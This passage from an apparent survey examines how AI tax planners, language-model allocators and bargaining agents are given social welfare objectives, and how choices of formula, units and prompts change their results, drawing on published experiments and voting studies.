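Karten and colleagues set the penalty for dissatisfaction so that being one bracket out of line halves a worker's utility. Satisfying a dissatisfied worker can thus double that worker's utility with no change in income or hours, and a tax schedule that satisfied everyone could raise welfare by around 100% in the same way. For the one worker whose utility they trace, the gap due to dissatisfaction began at about 30,000 units and had almost closed by the end. Much of the 93% may therefore come from simulated workers coming to like their tax rates. The paper doesn't separate this effect from gains in income or leisure, and it gives no corresponding percentage for isoelastic workers, who have no such penalty.

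Dividing by income causes a further problem. Suppose a worker earns 100 and has a utility of 50, which contributes 0.5 to the score. If a new tax leads the worker to earn 50 and have a utility of 40, the contribution rises to 0.8, although the worker is worse off. The AI Economist's inverse-income weights always add to 1, so halving everybody's income leaves them unchanged. In this formula, the weights can all rise together, so a planner could earn reward by discouraging work. A worker who chose zero hours would have an infinite weight, unless the program has a special rule for that case. The spread of pre-tax incomes stayed stable as the planner learned, which suggests that it didn't exploit this flaw much.

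### Leaving "best" to the model

*LLM Economist* still uses a written objective, a score that the planner is prompted to maximise and the simulation computes. Using a stronger model therefore changes only how well the planner maximises it. GPT-4o reached 98.2% of the maximum, compared with 90% for the small Llama model.

In TaxAgent, the language model receives a prompt listing the income and wealth of 50 households, the tax rates in earlier months, and past figures for productivity and equality. It must then propose rates that would build the society "that you consider best for society". Including those figures suggests that productivity and equality both matter, but the prompt doesn't specify how much productivity to give up for a given gain in equality. The model has to draw that trade-off from its earlier training, so a different model may pursue a different objective when given the same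 prompt.

Wang and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the model can design policy "without reliance on contentious welfare calculations". Yet they needed such a calculation to judge which tax was best, and they used equality times productivity. By that measure, TaxAgent did about as well as the US and Saez taxes for the first 40 of 120 months and better after that. It also did well overall when two other language models set the rates, apart from a dip after month 100 with GPT-4o. These results show that TaxAgent's choices scored well on the formula, but not that the model was trying to maximise it, since a planner aiming only to reduce poverty might have chosen similar rates.

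The formula differs from Zheng and colleagues' version. "Productivity" is the households' wealth, including savings, so a household that spends less counts as more productive, other things being equal. The formula in the appendix also multiplies one minus the Gini index by 49/50 instead of applying the small-group correction. By the method used earlier for rank-weighted sums, this gives the poorest household a weight of about 1.94 and the richest a weight of about 0.02, which is small but not zero.

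In TaxAgent's simulation, having no tax gave the lowest productivity, whereas in the AI Economist it always gave the highest. TaxAgent's households choose their spending as well as their work, and wages and prices rise when households want to buy more than the economy has produced. Whether redistribution reduces output at all depends on assumptions like these, before any welfare function is applied.

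Karten and colleagues delegated the choice differently, by letting workers elect the planner each year. In a society of three, two workers kept voting each other into office, and the third ended up with about 25% less utility. The elected planner had its own interests, so the original formula no longer described the planner's objective.

### Two planners trained by reinforcement learning

Zhang and colleagues wanted a planner that could learn from fewer trials. Their "social world model" is a network that predicts how a group will respond to a policy. To improve its predictions, it infers each agent's hidden traits, such as building skill, from complete episodes. A second network learns to infer the same traits partway through an episode, when the planner has to act. The planner can then train on predicted episodes as well as on the simulation itself.

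The test used the AI Economist's environment with four agents. The new planner achieved about the same output as one trained with PPO, but with more equality. A rival planner that also learned a predictive model, but didn't infer traits, raised equality but markedly reduced output. The results come from three runs of each method.

The paper doesn't make clear which welfare function produced these results. It defines social welfare as the sum of all agents' rewards (the utilitarian sum), but describes the tax planner as balancing productivity with equality and gives no separate formula for the planner's reward. The sum gives a planner far less reason to redistribute than the product of productivity and equality does. The higher equality was therefore a by-product if the planner trained on the sum, but part of what it was rewarded for if it trained on the product.

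Guo and colleagues state their reward precisely. Several governments each tax their own households, and a government with an above-average tax on capital loses some of it to the others. Each government maximises

E Σ βᵗ log(Yₜ) × (1 − Gini)

where Yₜ is its output in year t, β is the discount factor, and the Gini index covers both income and assets. The text calls the second factor the "inverse Gini index", but it means one minus the Gini index and can't exceed 1. (One divided by the Gini index would be a dangerous reward. It is 10 at a Gini index of 0.1 and 100 at 0.01, and it grows without limit as incomes equalise, so a planner could gain more from removing the last trace of inequality than from any amount of output.)

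They take the logarithm because extra output matters less to a rich society and because large numbers make training unstable. Both reasons are sensible, but the logarithm brings back the problem of units. Their simulated economies produce about 5.4 million units a year. At that level, a rise of only 0.7% in one minus the Gini index offsets a 10% fall in output. If the program recorded output in millions, the rise would have to be 6.7%. If the reward were simply equality times productivity, it would have to be 11% whatever the units. Recording output in millions instead of units therefore raises the required gain in equality about tenfold, although nobody would think of that choice as an ethical decision.

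There is also no welfare function for the governments as a group. Each has one for its own households, so the original difficulty recurs between governments, because each can raise its own score by drawing capital away from its neighbours. Guo and colleagues introduce this competition gradually during training, after the governments have learned to deal with their own households.

With two governments, the MGPPO algorithm raised output by 4.1% over a standard method and cut income inequality by 5.0%, although households consumed 4.8% less. With five, it had the lowest inequality, highest consumption and lowest output of the four algorithms compared. All four optimized the same reward, which gives output so little weight that it would be expected to favour such a result.

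### Language models as allocators

If a model's objective is implicit, researchers have to infer it from what the model does. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried this with 20 language models in *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard*. Each model played the mayor of a small town and assigned question-answering and mathematics tasks to 12 members, all smaller language models of very different ability. Members earned a commission for every task they received, even if they answered incorrectly, in which case the mayor could reassign the task to another member.

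The researchers built 63 sequences of 50 tasks in which the same members tended to do best throughout, so that the mayor continually had to weigh using the strongest members against sharing out the work. They measured efficiency as return on investment (correct answers divided by computing cost) and fairness as one minus the Gini index of tasks received, then multiplied the two to get an overall score. They also tested simple rules in place of a language model as mayor.

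| Who allocates | Fairness | Efficiency | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rule: the member with the fewest tasks so far | 0.96 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: a member with one of the best returns so far | 0.25 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the highest-scoring model | 0.59 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
| Random choice | 0.82 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.42 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

Random choice beat 15 of the 20 models, and two of the simple rules beat all 20. The models concentrated work on a few members. Shi and colleagues conclude from this that most models have a strong utilitarian orientation by default, but the evidence doesn't support that description very well.

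"Utilitarian" here refers to the town's return on investment, not the members' total welfare. If a member's welfare is the commission it earns, every assignment adds the same amount to total welfare, whoever gets it. A mayor maximizing total welfare would then have no reason to prefer strong members, and might even prefer weak ones, since a wrong answer can lead to a second assignment and a second commission.

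The models don't look like competent maximisers of efficiency either. GPT-5-High was about half as fair as random choice but only moderately more efficient, and the best return of any model, 69.5, was far below the 122.2 that a simple rule achieved. Poor judgement is a likelier explanation for some of the inequality. Each mayor began with the members' scores on standard tests, and several models, including GPT-5-High, kept favouring members with impressive scores over those that were giving good value. The leaderboard doesn't fully show whether an allocation is unequal because the allocator doesn't mind inequality or because it has misjudged who is productive.

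A test with known outcomes would come closer to measuring a model's values, because the model wouldn't have to predict anything. For example, researchers could ask it to choose between policies A, B and C from the earlier table, with utilities of (1, 9, 20), (4, 8, 12) and (5, 5, 6). If it behaved like an alpha-fair chooser, picking B would put its α between about 0.59 and 4.7, and further choices could narrow the range.

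### How far prompts move the models

Even the models' default behaviour on the leaderboard is a response to instructions. Each model acts as mayor under a standard prompt to allocate work "fairly and efficiently", and sees the town's return and Gini index after every assignment. Shi and colleagues then tested the five highest-scoring and five lowest-scoring models under four kinds of added pressure.

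| Addition to the prompt | Average change in fairness | Average change in efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Threat of dismissal for unfairness | +0.08 | −6.3 |
| Promise of a stronger position as mayor | +0.08 | −7.3 |
| Two softer appeals, to justice and to team values | +0.03 and +0.02 | −2.7 and −1.0 |

The models' responses varied widely, with the threat raising Claude Sonnet 4's fairness by 0.23 and o3's by 0.02. Shi and colleagues infer that the models, like people, respond more to concrete consequences than to moral argument. But the threat and the promise both begin with "You must be fair", an order that the softer appeals lack, so the models may simply have been following it. A prompt with the order but no threat or promise would have shown whether they were.

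They also found that models became less fair when limited to short reasoning, and describe this as a shift towards utilitarianism. Tencent's Hunyuan-TurboS doesn't fit that description. When it could write only one short sentence of explanation, its fairness dropped from 0.45 to 0.26 and its efficiency from 69 to 47, which looks more like worse allocation than a change of values.

All these models date from 2025, and later ones may behave differently. The sensitivity to wording is probably the more useful finding for anyone deploying a model as an allocator. A company that changes a prompt to save on computing costs could unintentionally alter who gets work, and the change in allocation would not be visible in its code.

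### Can anyone compare the percentage gains?

Karten and colleagues report a gain of 93%, and Zheng and colleagues report a gain of 8% for their earlier planner on a related inverse-income objective. These figures are not directly comparable. The first is a gain over US rates and the second is a gain over a tuned Saez tax, the simulated economies differ, and only the first includes a penalty for disliking one's taxes. Both percentages also depend on where utility is set to zero.

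The formula alone can greatly change the percentage gain. Guo and colleagues' results for five governments illustrate this because Guo and colleagues report output and inequality separately. MGPPO averaged an output of 5.21 million and an income Gini index of 0.294, while MAA2C, a standard algorithm, averaged 5.64 million and 0.367. The table shows MGPPO's gain over MAA2C under five formulas, calculated from those averages.

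| Formula | MGPPO's gain |
| --- | --- |
| Output alone | −7.6% |
| Output × (1 − Gini) | +3.1% |
| log(output in millions) × (1 − Gini) | +6.5% |
| log(output in single units) × (1 − Gini) | +11.0% |
| Output ÷ Gini | +15.4% |

The two economies are the same in every row. A reader who saw only "welfare rose by 11%" in one paper and "welfare rose by 3%" in another would naturally think the first planner had achieved more.

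Percentages can be informative within one paper, where the economy, objective and baseline stay fixed, as long as the score has a meaningful zero. To allow comparisons between papers, researchers would need to publish each agent's income, hours and utility under every tax, so that others could apply one formula to all the results. Power means would work for positive incomes, because their scores are in units of income. The reader would still have to choose α, and the ranking of planners might depend on that choice.

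## When designers disagree about the formula

A designer who controls a whole system can apply one formula throughout, but companies that train their agents separately may choose different formulas, each for defensible reasons, and discover the disagreement only when the agents interact. The people responsible for a system within a single organisation may also be unable to agree on a formula before training starts. For the first problem, researchers have proposed agents that adapt to a partner's formula, and for the second, a short list of policies that does well under many formulas.

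### A game with two good agreements

Stastny and colleagues use a small game to show how separately trained agents can fail. Two agents choose a concert at the same time, without talking, and are rewarded only if they choose the same one.

| | Agent 2 picks Bach | Agent 2 picks Stravinsky |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 picks Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| Agent 1 picks Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Bach scores higher on the utilitarian sum, 5 to 4, and Stravinsky scores higher on maximin, 2 to 1. Nash welfare, the product of the agents' returns, is 4 for both concerts. But if the agents can choose the concert by a coin flip they both see, their expected returns are 3 and 1.5, and the product rises to 4.5.

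Suppose agent 1's designer trained it on the sum and agent 2's designer chose maximin. Agent 1 goes to Bach, agent 2 goes to Stravinsky, and both get 0, although agreeing on either formula would have given agent 1 at least 2 and agent 2 at least 1. This can happen even when the designers aren't selfish. If they swap formulas, each agent picks the concert the other prefers, and both still get 0.

Stastny and colleagues call such a game a bargaining problem, meaning that it has several efficient equilibria and the agents prefer different ones. The designers need to agree on a formula in the asymmetric game above, but not in every bargaining problem. If the payoffs were (3, 2) for Bach and (2, 3) for Stravinsky, no outcome would beat a shared coin flip under the sum, Nash welfare or maximin, so they wouldn't need to agree on which formula to use.

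### Training apart and meeting later

In 2021, Stastny and colleagues trained pairs of small neural-network agents and then swapped partners between pairs. Two of their games, including a repeated prisoner's dilemma, have only one obvious way to cooperate, and newly paired agents usually cooperated. In the other two games, which were bargaining problems, scores fell slightly after the swap when both agents had trained on the same formula, and a lot when they had trained on different ones.

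One of the bargaining problems was a repeated version of the concert game. In the other, two coins appear at a time on a grid. The agents can collect the "cooperation" coin only by stepping on it together, and one of them gains more from it. An agent can collect the "disagreement" coin alone if it matches the agent's colour. Always collecting the cooperation coin maximises the sum of the agents' gains, but under a formula that penalises inequality, the agent that gains less from cooperation can take a disagreement coin now and then.

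The agents used a form of tit-for-tat. Each learned a cooperative policy by maximising a given formula, learned a separate policy for punishing its partner, and switched to punishment when the partner seemed to defect. The table gives the results for the coin game, scored from 0, where cooperation broke down completely, to 1, the best possible result under at least one of the two formulas.

| First agent accepts | Partner accepts the sum | Partner accepts the inequality penalty | Partner accepts both |
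| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The sum | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| The inequality penalty | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch ruined cooperation with the formulas assigned one way (0.12) but did no visible harm when they were swapped (0.92). In the first case, the agent trained on the sum probably treats its partner's collecting of disagreement coins as defection and punishes it. Stastny and colleagues report that agents punished partners who were only following a different impartial formula. With the formulas swapped, the agent that gains less never tries to collect a disagreement coin, so there is nothing to punish.

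Designers can also disagree without choosing a formula. In the concert game, the researchers tried LOLA, a learning method that has no explicit welfare function. Each agent considers how its behaviour will change what the other learns. Some pairs settled on Bach and others on Stravinsky, and agents from different pairs then failed to meet.

The agents knew each other's rewards exactly, which made disagreement easier to study. The researchers also discarded concert-game runs in which agents trained on the sum had learned to pick Stravinsky. This makes the comparison easier to interpret, but real agents may follow their designers' formulas less faithfully.

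### Agents with a menu of formulas

As a remedy, Stastny and colleagues proposed giving an agent a set of acceptable formulas. The agent starts with one. If its partner's behaviour fits a different formula in the set, the agent picks again at random, and it punishes only what it still judges to be defection. They call such policies norm-adaptive.

In the concert game, two agents that each accept both the sum and maximin have an even chance of matching each time they pick, so on average they miss one concert before they settle on the same function. In the coin game, the worst mismatch improved from 0.12 to 0.69 when only the partner had a menu of welfare functions, and to 0.91 when only the first agent had one.

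Menus don't help if they have no formula in common, and in the experiments coordination failed in exactly those cases. But the designers' favourite formulas can differ. A designer who accepts the sum or Nash welfare could work with one who accepts maximin or Nash welfare, if their agents can see the same coin flip.

Every formula that could serve as a default lacks some property that people want. The results of the sum and maximin depend on the units used to measure each agent's utility. Nash welfare doesn't have this problem, but an agent can end up worse off under it because some of the available outcomes improved. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, which gives each agent the same fraction of the most it could have gained, has neither fault, but its result can depend on options that nobody picks.

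Garrido-Merchán compares Nash welfare with the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution when a risk-neutral agent and a risk-averse agent split a pie. If the risk-averse agent's utility is the square root of its share, the risk-neutral agent gets about 67% of the pie under Nash welfare and 62% under Kalai-Smorodinsky. He describes the decision between the two methods as a choice of axiom, not of optimiser.

### What flexibility costs

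An agent that accepts several formulas gives an advantage to a partner that accepts only one. The next table shows what agents with different menus of formulas get per concert in the concert game once they have settled.

| | Agent 2 accepts only maximin | Agent 2 accepts both |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent 1 accepts only the sum | 0, 0 | 4, 1 |
| Agent 1 accepts both | 2, 2 | 3, 1.5 on average |

If the other agent is flexible, agent 1 gets 4 instead of 3 by insisting on the sum, and agent 2 gets 2 instead of 1.5 by insisting on maximin. Each designer therefore wants the other's agent to be the flexible one, but if both agents insist, both get nothing. This makes the choice of menus a game of chicken. In the equilibrium where both designers choose at random, each insists a third of the time, so cooperation fails in one pairing in nine.

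Replacing a single formula with a menu that includes it can make a player worse off when the partner is flexible, as agent 1's drop from 4 to 3 shows. Stastny and colleagues write that the change makes neither player worse off, which is right when the partner insists on a different formula.

They also argue that no cleverer policy can escape the trade-off. Suppose agent 1 could get more than 2 by sticking to its own formula against a partner committed to Stravinsky. It would then have a reason to break the Stravinsky agreement, so that agreement wouldn't be an equilibrium. By the same reasoning, agent 2 can't get more than 1 by holding out against Bach. An agent that gives way can do better for the pair, but its partner then has a reason to hold out. (The researchers state this limit for every mismatch, but their argument doesn't cover agents that each follow the formula favouring the other.)

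In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) later proposed a way to secure a minimum for both sides without requiring either to give way. They consider agents that can read each other's code. Each agent works out what would happen if neither gave way. If that outcome is wasteful and both programs name the same improvement, the agents play the improvement instead.

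Their example is a meeting with three possible slots, worth (3, 1), (1, 3) and (1, 1) to the two agents. Agents that insist on their favourite slots never meet, but both can name the third slot as a fallback. Since 1 is the least that either agent gets from any efficient agreement, a partner can't gain anything extra by being stubborn with an agent that is willing to accept that slot. In the concert game, the same guarantee would be 2 for agent 1 and 1 for agent 2, which is much better than nothing but adds up to less than either agreement. The result requires readable code, and each designer must expect that partners won't punish an agent for being willing to renegotiate.

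Another approach limits the damage when bargaining turns to threats. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (2026), Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues tried to make language-model agents respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat against the person they represent. Opponents can then threaten to burn money instead, which has the same effect on the agent but does less harm if carried out. Fine-tuning and added control code worked better than prompting alone.

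### Later tests with language models

Language models often fail at bargaining problems even when the formulas agree on the best outcome. *GT-HarmBench* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 1,535 high-stakes scenarios. In symmetric versions of the concert game, the models reached an outcome with the highest total payoff 47% of the time on average, about as often as two players tossing separate coins would. When both players wanted the same outcome, the figure was 80%. Disagreement between formulas can't explain the gap, because the sum, Nash welfare and maximin all pick the same best outcomes in these games.

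Whether it helps to pair different models seems to depend on whether they can talk:

- Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues (2026), in *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models*, found that models from the same family coordinated better without communication, and that more reasoning didn't help.
- In the negotiations of *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), mixed pairs did better when their goals conflicted strongly. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 Mini together reached 79.8% joint efficiency, compared with 63.7% and 68.2% when each played a copy of itself.

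Aharon and colleagues also had models play against recorded human choices in a game of dividing disks, where any disagreement lowered both players' payoffs. As in the concert game, insisting hurt both sides. Prompting a 20-billion-parameter model to be greedy cut its average payoff from 28.5 to 25.3 and the human players' from 18.8 to 15.0.

Some failures come from overlooking good agreements. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had one model play three representatives, each with a veto. Two of the four plans benefited every group, and the representatives approved every such plan that reached a vote. Yet the model proposed one of these in only 6 of 60 games. When Ali showed the proposer how many groups would gain under each plan, it proposed one in 31 games, about as often as if it had picked at random.

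None of these experiments gives two agents rival welfare functions. *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026) comes closest. In it, two language models negotiate how to allocate scarce hospital resources among eight patients. One receives documents on an ethical framework, such as utilitarianism or Rawlsian justice, while the other has no framework or a prompt that favours certain demographic groups. The final allocation sometimes met fairness criteria that neither agent's own proposal met.

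But even the agents with a framework didn't consistently pursue it. Researchers who paired a utilitarian agent with a Rawlsian one would therefore have to check that each was maximising its formula. They could run such a test in *Welfare Diplomacy* (2023), a variant of the board game Diplomacy for language models, because its players prefer different efficient equilibria.

### A short list for every power mean

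Designers in the same organisation who disagree about the formula can compare finished policies instead. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (Kim, Moondra and colleagues, 2025) shows how to compute a portfolio, a short list of policies that covers every power mean from maximin (p = −∞) to the average (p = 1). If the designers set a threshold of, say, 90%, then for every p in that range, at least one policy on the list achieves at least 90% of the best possible score.

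Among policies A (1, 9, 20), B (4, 8, 12) and C (5, 5, 6) from the earlier table, B reaches 80% of the best average (8 against 10) and 80% of the best minimum (4 against 5). It scores above 80% on the formulas in between, so B alone is an 80% portfolio. A 90% portfolio needs all three policies, because only A reaches 90% on the average, only B on Nash welfare and only C on the minimum.

The algorithm works upwards from the maximin end:

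1. Start at p = −ln N / ln(1/c), where N is the number of agents and c is the chosen fraction. For 12 agents and 90%, this is about −23.6. The best policy at this p also meets the target for every lower p.
2. Add that policy to the list.
3. Search for a higher p up to which the policy still meets the target, by repeatedly halving the interval.
4. Find the best policy at the new p, add it, and continue until the list covers everything up to p = 1.

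The search doesn't have to check every p. A policy's power mean and the best achievable score never fall as p rises. So if a policy's score at the bottom of an interval is at least 90% of the best score at the top, the policy meets the 90% target for every p in between.

The proof limits the list to about 1 + 2 ln κ / ln(1/c) policies, where κ is the largest possible reward per step divided by the smallest. With κ = 100 and a 90% target (c = 0.9), the limit is about 88 policies, regardless of the number of agents.

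### How many policies it took

Kim and colleagues needed far fewer in their experiments. They tested the method on simulated disaster aid for 12 groups of neighbourhoods, on a simulated taxi serving four routes, and on a model of a real health programme in India, where staff decide which mothers to call. The table shows each list's weakest result across the range of p, as a fraction of the best score.

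| Policies on the list | Disaster aid | Health calls | Taxi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.706 | 0.924 | 0.66 |
| 2 | 0.904 | 0.982 | 0.61 |
| 3 | 0.937 | 0.982 | 0.97 |
| 5 | 1.000 | 0.994 | not reported |
| 10 | not reported | not reported | 0.99 |

In the health programme, a single policy scored at least 92% of the best under every power mean, so by this measure the staff would have had little reason to argue over which mean to use. But a policy can score well under every formula and still give an individual much less than another policy would. B scores at least 80% of the best under every formula, but agent 3 gets 12 under B and 20 under A.

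The values of p need to be chosen carefully. Ten taxi policies trained at random values reached only 0.65. But choosing carefully takes a lot of computation, because the algorithm has to search for the best policy at many values of p that it doesn't end up using. Choosing five disaster aid policies this way took 62 searches, and choosing ten taxi policies took 144. A version that needs less computation runs one search per policy, each time in the middle of the interval that seems worst covered. It reached 0.990 with seven health policies but got no higher than 0.921 for disaster aid.

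In all three experiments, "best" meant best among a fixed set of policies that the researchers had already trained, so a score of 1.000 doesn't rule out a better policy outside the set. The guarantee assumes an exact search and strictly positive rewards, but the taxi policies came from Fan and colleagues' Welfare Q-Learning, which may not find the best policy, and the taxi's rewards include zeros and penalties. One list of eight taxi policies reached 87%, short of its 90% target.

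### Disagreements that remain

A portfolio's guarantee doesn't cover formulas outside the family. Suppose a fifth policy, E, gives the three agents 4, 9 and 9. Equality times productivity ranks E first, with a score of 17 to B's 16. But under every power mean, A, B or C beats E, so the algorithm has no reason to list it. B is a close substitute here, but the guarantee doesn't ensure that there will be one in general. Designers who accept the whole family still need a procedure for choosing from the list.

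The list also depends on how the designer measures utility. If agent 1's utilities double, A becomes (2, 9, 20), B becomes (8, 8, 12) and C becomes (10, 5, 6). Only B now meets the 90% target, and C is no longer best under any power mean. People who disagree about whether the agents' units are comparable will therefore disagree about which policies belong on the list.

The same is true of agents with menus. Doubling agent 2's payoffs in the concert game makes the payoff pairs (4, 2) for Bach and (2, 4) for Stravinsky. The game is then symmetric, and a shared coin flip is optimal under the sum, Nash welfare and maximin. So whether the two designers have anything to disagree about depends on the units they use to measure agent 2's enjoyment.

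## Taking the objective from votes, choices and past decisions

Designers who can't settle on a formula, or on the units to put into it, can take the objective from other people's preferences. They can let people vote on the results, ask them to choose a principle before they know how it will affect them, or infer an objective from policymakers' past decisions. Each method still leaves the designer with choices that affect the objective.

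### An investment game with three rival rules

In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (2022), Koster, Balaguer and colleagues trained a planner whose reward was votes. They used an investment game with four players and ten rounds. In each round, every player receives some coins and decides how many to put into a shared fund. The fund grows by 60%, and a redistribution rule divides it among the players, who also keep the coins they didn't contribute.

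One "head" player always receives 10 coins a round. The three "tail" players receive the same amount as one another, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group. The planner's rule had three main rivals:

- The strict egalitarian rule divides the fund equally.
- The libertarian rule gives each player 1.6 times what that player contributed.
- The liberal egalitarian rule divides the fund in proportion to the fraction of their coins that players contributed.

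Suppose the head player contributes 5 of its 10 coins and each tail player contributes all 4 of its coins. The fund grows from 17 coins to 27.2.

| Rule | Head player's payout | Each tail player's payout |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Libertarian | 8.0 | 6.4 |
| Liberal egalitarian | 3.9 | 7.8 |

All three rules have drawbacks. Under the strict egalitarian rule, players get back only 0.4 of each coin they contribute, and contributions fell over the ten rounds. The libertarian rule makes contributing worthwhile but preserves the initial inequality. The liberal egalitarian rule gives the head player little reason to take part. When the tail players contribute everything, the head player ends the round with 8.8 coins if they do the same and 10 if they contribute nothing. When people played under this rule with unequal endowments, tail players learned to contribute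 more, but head players didn't.

### Training on simulated voters

Training the planner on live players would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues built simulated ones:

1. They trained neural networks on earlier games to imitate how people contribute.
2. They modelled voting. In pilot games, the best predictor of a player's vote was relative payout, meaning what the player got from the fund divided by the player's endowment. A simulated player was therefore more likely to vote for the rule that gave it the higher relative payout over the game.
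3. The planner adjusted its rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against the liberal egalitarian rule, which had been the strongest rival in a simulated tournament.
4. New groups of people played ten rounds under the planner's rule and ten under a rival, and then voted. The researchers could use the new data to improve the simulated players and repeat the process.

After voting, each group played four more rounds for money. A rule's chance of being used was its share of the group's four votes, so nobody could gain by voting strategically.

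The voting model works much like a weighted social welfare function. With the researchers' settings, if a tail player with an endowment of 2 is undecided between two rules, one extra coin over the whole game raises the chance of winning that player's vote from 50% to 67%. For an undecided head player, an extra coin raises the chance only to 53.5%. The planner therefore had a strong incentive to favour poorer players, although its objective included no formula for equality.

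Unlike a sum, the number of votes barely changes when someone who is already opposed loses more. Taking 20 coins from an undecided head player cuts the chance of that vote from 50% to about 6%. Taking another 40 barely reduces the planner's expected votes any further. The power to stop contributing is what protects the head player in this game.

### How people voted

| Rival to the planner's rule | Votes for the planner's rule | Share |
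| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict egalitarian | 513 of 776 | 66% |
| Libertarian | 450 of 740 | 61% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 951 of 1,744 | 55% |
| Rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 421 of 736 | 57% |

(The first three rows add up to 3,260 votes, although the paper gives 2,508 participants for that experiment.)

The planner's rule resembles the liberal egalitarian one because it pays players according to the fraction of their endowment they contribute. A tail player who gives 4 coins out of 4 therefore receives more than a head player who gives 5 out of 10. But the planner's rule also punishes free riders, paying almost nothing to players who contribute less than about half their coins.

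The punishment seems to have mattered most when players started out equal. In that case, the liberal egalitarian and libertarian rules are identical, and the planner's rule won 64.5% of the votes against the liberal egalitarian rule. Its share was 54.5% under moderate inequality and 47.4% under the greatest inequality, and the latter was not statistically different from an even split. So the evidence that people prefer the planner's rule to its closest rival is weakest when redistribution matters most.

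The rule in the last row of the table shows what can happen when a planner misjudges how people behave. Koster and colleagues trained it in the same way, except that the simulated players maximised their own returns instead of imitating people. When endowments were unequal, the rule paid mainly the three tail players, which seemed likely to win three of the four votes. But real head players soon stopped contributing, so the fund shrank and the tail players lost out too.

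The planner also did better than people in the same role. Sixty-one former players trained for about an hour as referees who divided the fund, and they were paid £2 for each vote they won. In groups where the head player had 10 coins and the others had 4, 62.4% of voters preferred the planner's rule. The referees were less willing than the planner to give the head player a low payout, and they didn't reward tail players enough for giving most of the little they had.

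### What the votes measure

These votes measure which of two rules people would rather play under again after trying both. This is more informative than asking them about an abstract principle, because players had seen how each rule affected their own earnings. But the result depends on who voted. All the participants came from crowdsourcing sites in the UK and the US, and the researchers assigned the endowments at random, so no head player had earned the larger endowment.

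The poorer players also outnumbered the richer one by three to one in every unequal group. In a group with three rich players and one poor one, the same training could produce a rule that neglects the poor player, because losing that player's vote would matter no more than losing the richer player's vote does here. Koster and colleagues acknowledge this risk of majority tyranny. They argue that it is less acute in their game because the disadvantaged outnumber the advantaged in real income distributions, and they suggest adding protections for minorities to the objective. A designer would then have to decide how strong to make those protections, which is the sort of choice that voting was meant to avoid.

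The way the game presented the rules could also have affected votes. Everyone first played ten rounds with equal division, and the screen later showed each referee's payouts as a change from an equal split. The researchers checked this by adding rounds under the libertarian rule before the vote, and players still preferred the planner's rule.

### Maximising the total in a common-pool game

In *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) gave their next planner a different objective, the total number of coins that players kept, summed over all players and rounds. The researchers chose this formula themselves. It is the utilitarian sum with coins as utility.

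In this game, a pool starts with 200 units. Each round, the planner divides some or all of the pool among four players, who decide how much to return. Whatever they return grows by 40% and goes back into the pool, which can never exceed 200. If players keep too much, the pool runs out and the game ends. The researchers compared the planner with three simple rules in games of up to 40 rounds:

- Equal division encouraged free riding, and the pool usually collapsed. All four players were still active at the end in only 5% of games.
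- Division in proportion to what players had returned in the previous round kept the pool going longer, but a player who returned nothing got nothing the next time and so could never return anything again. No game ended with all four players active.
- An even mixture of the two kept all four players active to the end in 30% of games.

Players kept about two and a half times as many coins under the planner as under the proportional rule, the best of the three by that measure. The coins were also divided more equally, with a Gini index of just over 0.2 rather than just under 0.4. The planner excluded players who returned little, but usually for only one to five rounds, and then made them a generous offer. All four players were active at the end in about 36% of the planner's games, only a little more often than under the mixture.

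The planner was not rewarded for equality, but it shared more equally when the pool was large, presumably because a player who receives nothing can't help refill it. A utilitarian planner can therefore reduce inequality when excluding people lowers the total, but this result is no reason to expect the same when excluding them barely affects the total.

Koster and colleagues then wrote a simple rule that imitates the planner. It mixes equal and proportional division, and the weight on equal division is (pool/200)²², which is 100% when the pool is full, 32% at 190 units, 10% at 180 and practically zero at 100. In a direct comparison, an improved version of the planner produced a higher total than this rule but also more inequality. Players rated the simple rule as fairer and easier to understand, and were more willing to play under it again.

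The researchers describe the change from votes to long-term welfare as an advance on their earlier method. In this case, however, players liked the simple rule better, even though the planner produced a higher total. The ratings are less informative than the earlier votes because each group played under only one of the two, so players couldn't compare them. The researchers also explained how the simple rule worked, but told the planner's groups only that it aimed to make everyone as much money as possible. Players may have preferred the explanation as much as the division of coins. As before, all the participants were from the UK and the US.

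### Choosing a principle behind a veil of ignorance

People who know their own position may vote for whatever benefits them. John Rawls's veil of ignorance, a thought experiment, removes this motive by asking people to choose principles for a society without knowing what place they will have in it. Rawls predicted that they would give priority to the worst-off, whereas Harsanyi predicted that they would maximise total welfare.

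Weidinger, McKee and colleagues (2023), in *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems*, tested this with a tree-harvesting game for four players and an AI assistant. Some players had fields full of trees, and others had fields with very few. Each group had one human participant, and the other three players were really computer programs. The participant chose a principle for the assistant, either to "collect as many trees as possible", which meant working in the rich fields, or to collect trees for the most disadvantaged players. Some participants knew which field was theirs when they chose, and the others found out only afterwards.

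The researchers recruited 2,508 people for five studies and analysed data from the 2,101 who passed a comprehension test. The table compares participants behind the veil with those who knew their position.

| Study | What was different | Recruited | Odds ratio for helping the worst-off |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Basic version | 239 | 9.3 |
| 2 | Basic version, larger sample | 890 | 2.6 |
| 3 | Participants harvested in real time | 891 | 2.2 |
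| 4 | Participants knew the others were programs | 253 | 4.5 |
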